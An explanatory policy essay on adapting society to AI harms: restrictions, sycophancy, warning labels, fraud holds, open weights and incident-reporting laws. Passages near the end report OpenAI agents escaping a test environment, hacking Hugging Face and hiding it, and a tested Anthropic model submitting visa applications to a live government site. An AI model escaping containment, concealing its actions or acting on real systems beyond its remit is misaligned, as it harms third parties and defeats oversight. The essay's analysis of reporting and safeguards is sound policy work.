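Governments and companies can reduce harm by restricting AI models or by preparing society for models that are already in use. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that both are necessary. They use the term "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from a model after it has spread, much as sea walls reduce the harm from climate change without cutting emissions.

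Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less effective as models get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users also find ways around safeguards, small teams can remove them from models they download, and models sometimes leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after researchers got access. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that won't discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder a medical student.

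The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails tailored to a company's staff.

| Kind of adaptation | Example against phishing | Nearest term in the harm sum |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: fewer harmful uses | Make staff contact details harder to find | Exposure |
| Defence: fewer uses that succeed | Train staff and flag suspicious emails | Harm per exposure |
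| Remedy: less damage after a success | Keep false documents among the real ones | Severity |

The table has no row for vulnerability because a government can aim any of these measures at the people most at risk. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claims about how well they work.

### Reducing exposure

Developers try to stop criminals from using their models by training the models to refuse, monitoring for misuse and banning accounts. In AISI's fraud test, uncensored models gave ready-to-use material at four times the overall rate, so refusals probably make crime more laborious. But the test measured only the models' replies, and counts of banned accounts don't show that fraud fell. A better test would track whether a banned group sent fewer scam messages on messaging services after the ban.

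Identity checks are another way to limit misuse. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require proof that a human is behind each new account, which would make it harder to spread disinformation with bots. The check would also affect honest users, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Age checks have a similar drawback, since a company can't reliably identify teenagers without also checking adults. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers protects only those the company recognises as teenagers, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. An evaluation would therefore need to measure both the share of teenagers who get the safer version and how much safer it is.

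OpenAI also reminds users to take breaks. In the French trial, people who had personal conversations with AI every day became lonelier, so talking less might help. However, reminders may not make people talk less. OpenAI could test them by showing them to a random half of users and comparing use and loneliness between the two halves.

All of these measures can push people towards less safe systems. Suppose a measure stops a share $b$ of risky use, a share $d$ of the stopped use moves to another system, and that system is $k$ times as harmful per use. Total harm, as a multiple of its earlier level, is then

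$$1 - b + b\,d\,k$$

In a hypothetical case, a company stops 80% of the risky use of its system, and 30% of the stopped use moves to another system. If the other system is twice as harmful, total harm falls by 32%. If it is four times as harmful, total harm rises by 16%. The company's own figures would improve by 80% in both cases.

People who stop using a chatbot may also lose something useful. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial, found that one session with a chatbot designed to challenge people's beliefs about their breakup reduced distress more after seven days than questionnaires alone. A smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. The control group did no comparable exercise, so a workbook might have helped just as much. Still, a ban on emotional conversations would remove helpful ones like these along with the harmful ones.

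### Changing how models reply

Better replies can make a chatbot safer without turning anyone away. The estimated share of bad replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm nearly halved between 2024 and 2025, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show how many injuries the better models prevented.

The evidence on sycophancy is stronger in one respect, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues described an imaginary quarrel to 804 people and randomly showed them either a reply that affirmed the user's actions or one that matched most people's view of the quarrel. A further study used live conversations about participants' own conflicts. The results suggest that reducing sycophancy would make users less certain that they were right and more willing to make amends, at least in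 intention.

Users may not welcome less sycophantic chatbots. Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A company that made its chatbot more candid could therefore lose customers to a more flattering rival. This is an argument for a rule that applies to every company, but the rule would have to define sycophancy precisely enough to test for it.

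A regulator could also limit how human a chatbot seems. In AISI's month-long trial with Oxford, people who used colder versions became less attached but showed no detectable gain in wellbeing, so the case for a limit depends on harms that take longer to appear or affect only a few people.

### Prompts to check an answer

Many products now show a disclaimer, a source or a confidence level beside an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images with an AI's help. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. They generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad,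 and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

The difference matters because a warning can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In the earlier invented example, doctors made 105 errors on 1,000 scans with an AI's help. Suppose a warning halves their overreliance, from 50% to 25%, but doubles their underreliance, from 25% to 50%.

| Doctors' errors | On the 900 scans the AI gets right | On the 100 scans it gets wrong | Total |
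|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| With the warning | 90 | 40 | 130 |

If a study reported only overreliance, this warning would look like a success, even though the doctors would be making 25 more errors than before it. They would still be making fewer than the 200 errors they made without AI.

Showing users more detail about a model's uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often, and marking it for relations between facts discouraged them from checking other sources. The study used the model's own uncertainty estimates without correction, so more accurate estimates might have worked better.

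*PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explaining the AI's answers led people to accept them whether they were right or wrong, while giving people sources they could check reduced overreliance on wrong answers. But doctors in a dermatology study often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Earlier research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that asking people to think before they accept an answer also reduces overreliance, but users rate such systems less favourably. Making checking more worthwhile reduced overreliance too. An employer can do that by giving staff time to check, which costs money but doesn't depend on anyone noticing a label.

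### Labels and warnings about AI

The simplest proposal is to tell people when they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in a persuasion experiment, combining a notice that the chatbot was an AI with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy the chatbot argued for rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the notice and label and by 12.6 points among those who did not. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the label, so they had noticed it. After adjustment, the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from about −2 to +2 points, so any benefit is probably small. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did make it less persuasive.

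Brief lessons that warn people about AI persuasion also appear to work. In a meta-analysis of several experiments, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that these lessons cut the persuasive effect by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The reduction did not differ detectably between topics. The analysis included every experiment the team had run on the lessons, so no failed trials were left out, but other researchers still need to repeat the result.

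Flattery seems harder to warn against than political persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), the more detailed labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. The researchers suggest that the influence works through feeling understood, which a factual warning doesn't address, and that people believe flattery sways others but not themselves. This could explain the difference, since people who would resist a chatbot they knew was trying to change their mind have little reason to resist one that agrees with them.

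*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study by Gamage and colleagues in which labels on synthetic social media content changed people's beliefs about whether AI was involved but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. Provenance records, which show when a photo was taken and edited, may be more useful to journalists verifying a picture than to people scrolling past it.

Warnings also have a drawback that these experiments mostly don't measure. A warning that halves the effect of every argument does the same to accurate ones, and AI labels have made people doubt true text. Researchers should therefore test whether a warning helps people distinguish true claims from false ones, as AISI did in its trial of chatbots and search.

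### Protecting the people most at risk

Training aims to make people less vulnerable before they meet a scam. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier phishing studies, including a 2017 study in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching people rules did. In a 2021 study, researchers used a model to predict who would fall for phishing websites and used the predictions to guide their warnings. People who got these warnings made between a sixth and a third as many transactions on the sites as the comparison groups. Both studies predate ChatGPT. Since then, a rule such as "look for spelling mistakes" has lost most of its usefulness, but a warning based on the website or the user's behaviour may not have.

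A related idea, inoculation, involves showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they will recognise the real thing later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes using it against the harms of AI, describes a field experiment that placed 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies before YouTube clips. About 5.4 million users saw them. Few other kinds of training could reach so many people so cheaply, but recognising scapegoating in a video is quite different from resisting a companion chatbot.

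The people who most need help spotting scams may not want it. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a study of AI-generated help in spotting scam messages, participants under 25 were the worst at recognising job scams and found the help least useful for that type of scam. Participants who were already good at spotting scams valued the help most. An optional tool could therefore widen the gap between the groups. A bank that checks every payment avoids this problem because its customers don't need to seek protection.

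### Delays and refunds by banks

A bank can hold a suspicious payment while it contacts the customer, who may then realise that the payment is a scam. Holds also delay some honest payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles a million payments, of which 200 are scams, and its software flags 80% of the scams and 1% of everything else. The bank would delay about 10,000 honest payments to catch 160 scams, or roughly 62 for each scam. If half the victims insisted on paying anyway, perhaps because the scammer had told them what to say, the bank would delay twice as many honest payments for each scam it stopped. A bank could measure the benefit by holding a random half of borderline payments and comparing losses between the two halves.

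Refunds make a scam less severe for the victim by moving the loss to the bank, which then has more reason to prevent the next one. The Payment Systems Regulator and UK Finance disagree on whether authorised push payment fraud has fallen since the UK's reimbursement rule began. The rule applied across the industry, so researchers have no obvious group of similar British banks outside it for comparison. Refunds also can't reverse the distress of a romance scam, and some customers may take less care if they expect their money back.

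### Models that nobody can recall

Most of the measures above assume that a company controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a safer version but can't make people switch to it. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of these open-weight models, and that the models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

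In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No company would see such a worm in its logs, so *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for incident reporting that is independent of the large developers.

Refusing to release weights would avoid the problem but give up benefits, including cheaper innovation and outside scrutiny of models. Bernardi and colleagues prefer staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually so that others have time to prepare. If banks, schools and hospitals don't use that time, staged release only delays the harm.

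### Who must report incidents

Better records would help show which of these measures work. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave three purposes for a national reporting system: to show regulators how AI causes harm in practice, to coordinate the response to major incidents, and to give early warning of larger harms. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports.

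| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
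| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California |

None of these laws requires the reports to be published. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them, and Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Article 72 of the AI Act and Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice also require providers to monitor their systems after release. Neither explains how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

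In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet their reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

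GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and follow-up checks on whether developers fixed the problem. To encourage early reports, it suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report candidly from some penalties.

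Near misses are valuable partly because they are more common than harms. If 1 near miss in 100 led to harm, a regulator might record 200 near misses and 2 harms in a year. If better safety then halved both, the fall to about 100 near misses would almost certainly reflect a real change, but the fall to about 1 harm could easily be chance. The first years of a new reporting duty would be hard to interpret, though, because reporting would be growing.

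The United States has since moved towards federal incident reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and appointed an official to design the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

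These rules deal mostly with sudden, serious events. They would do little to measure fraud, emotional dependence or overreliance, where each case is small and the developer may never hear of it. For those harms, requiring developers to publish usage figures might be more useful than requiring them to report incidents. If chatbot companies had to use the same definitions to report how many users discuss suicide and how often the replies are bad, researchers wouldn't have to apply OpenAI's test results to the whole market.

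### What the UK government and MPs propose

The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, especially about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by mid-October, according to Rough.

On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government will extend two pilots that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its computer systems. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI will work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because these incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government will also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to get serious AI incidents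 and near misses reported.

Only the pilots have a reported result, and we can't estimate how many attacks their 1,000 fixes prevented without knowing how many of the weaknesses criminals would have found. The reporting plan has no details yet. The government says the Bill aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so reports under it may tell us much about critical overreliance but little about chatbots and teenagers.

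MPs want to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry the day after the announcement, and said it would assess the Bill's proposals against evidence on how companies test models and report incidents (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which the MPs say does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when AISI disagrees with their safety assessments.

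The committee also proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. A general duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law, whereas a list of banned practices needs constant updating. But a court or regulator would have to decide how much prevention is enough, which is difficult without the definitions of acceptable harm that the committee also finds missing. The MPs would combine the duty with targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

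### Whether to act before the evidence is complete

Supporters of early action say that waiting can also do harm. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and for a law covering every sector, arguing that growth and public trust both depend on it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also stressed trust, telling a parliamentary committee that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to adopt it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, but wants the rules to be proportionate and focused on the greatest risks.

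Bernardi and colleagues add that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and that AI is changing much faster. Some damage may also be hard to undo. For example, if AI disrupted the labour market badly enough to cause social instability, later help might not repair the damage.

The case against moving quickly is that early rules may address the wrong risks and protect the wrong companies. A House of Lords committee argued in 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should rebalance towards opportunity, or Britain would fall behind and depend on foreign technology firms. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves (SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)). The committee still asked ministers to tackle near-term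 security and societal risks, so its objection, made before the incidents of 2026, was to acting on the wrong evidence.

Labelling a chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on persuasion, although the measure sounds sensible and is inexpensive. A government that relied on the label would have wrongly believed that people were protected. Researchers learned this from a single experiment, so testing whether a measure works need not take years.

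The cost of delaying a measure depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose a measure costs £10 million a year and would prevent £50 million of losses a year if it worked. With a 1 in 2 chance of success, its net benefit averages £15 million a year, so a two-year delay loses £30 million. With a 1 in 10 chance, it loses £5 million a year on average, so it makes sense to test it first. The calculation changes if the government can introduce the measure for a randomly chosen half of users and withdraw it if it fails, because testing and protection then begin together. This is possible for a break reminder but not for the release of a model's weights, so the argument for acting early is stronger for weight releases.
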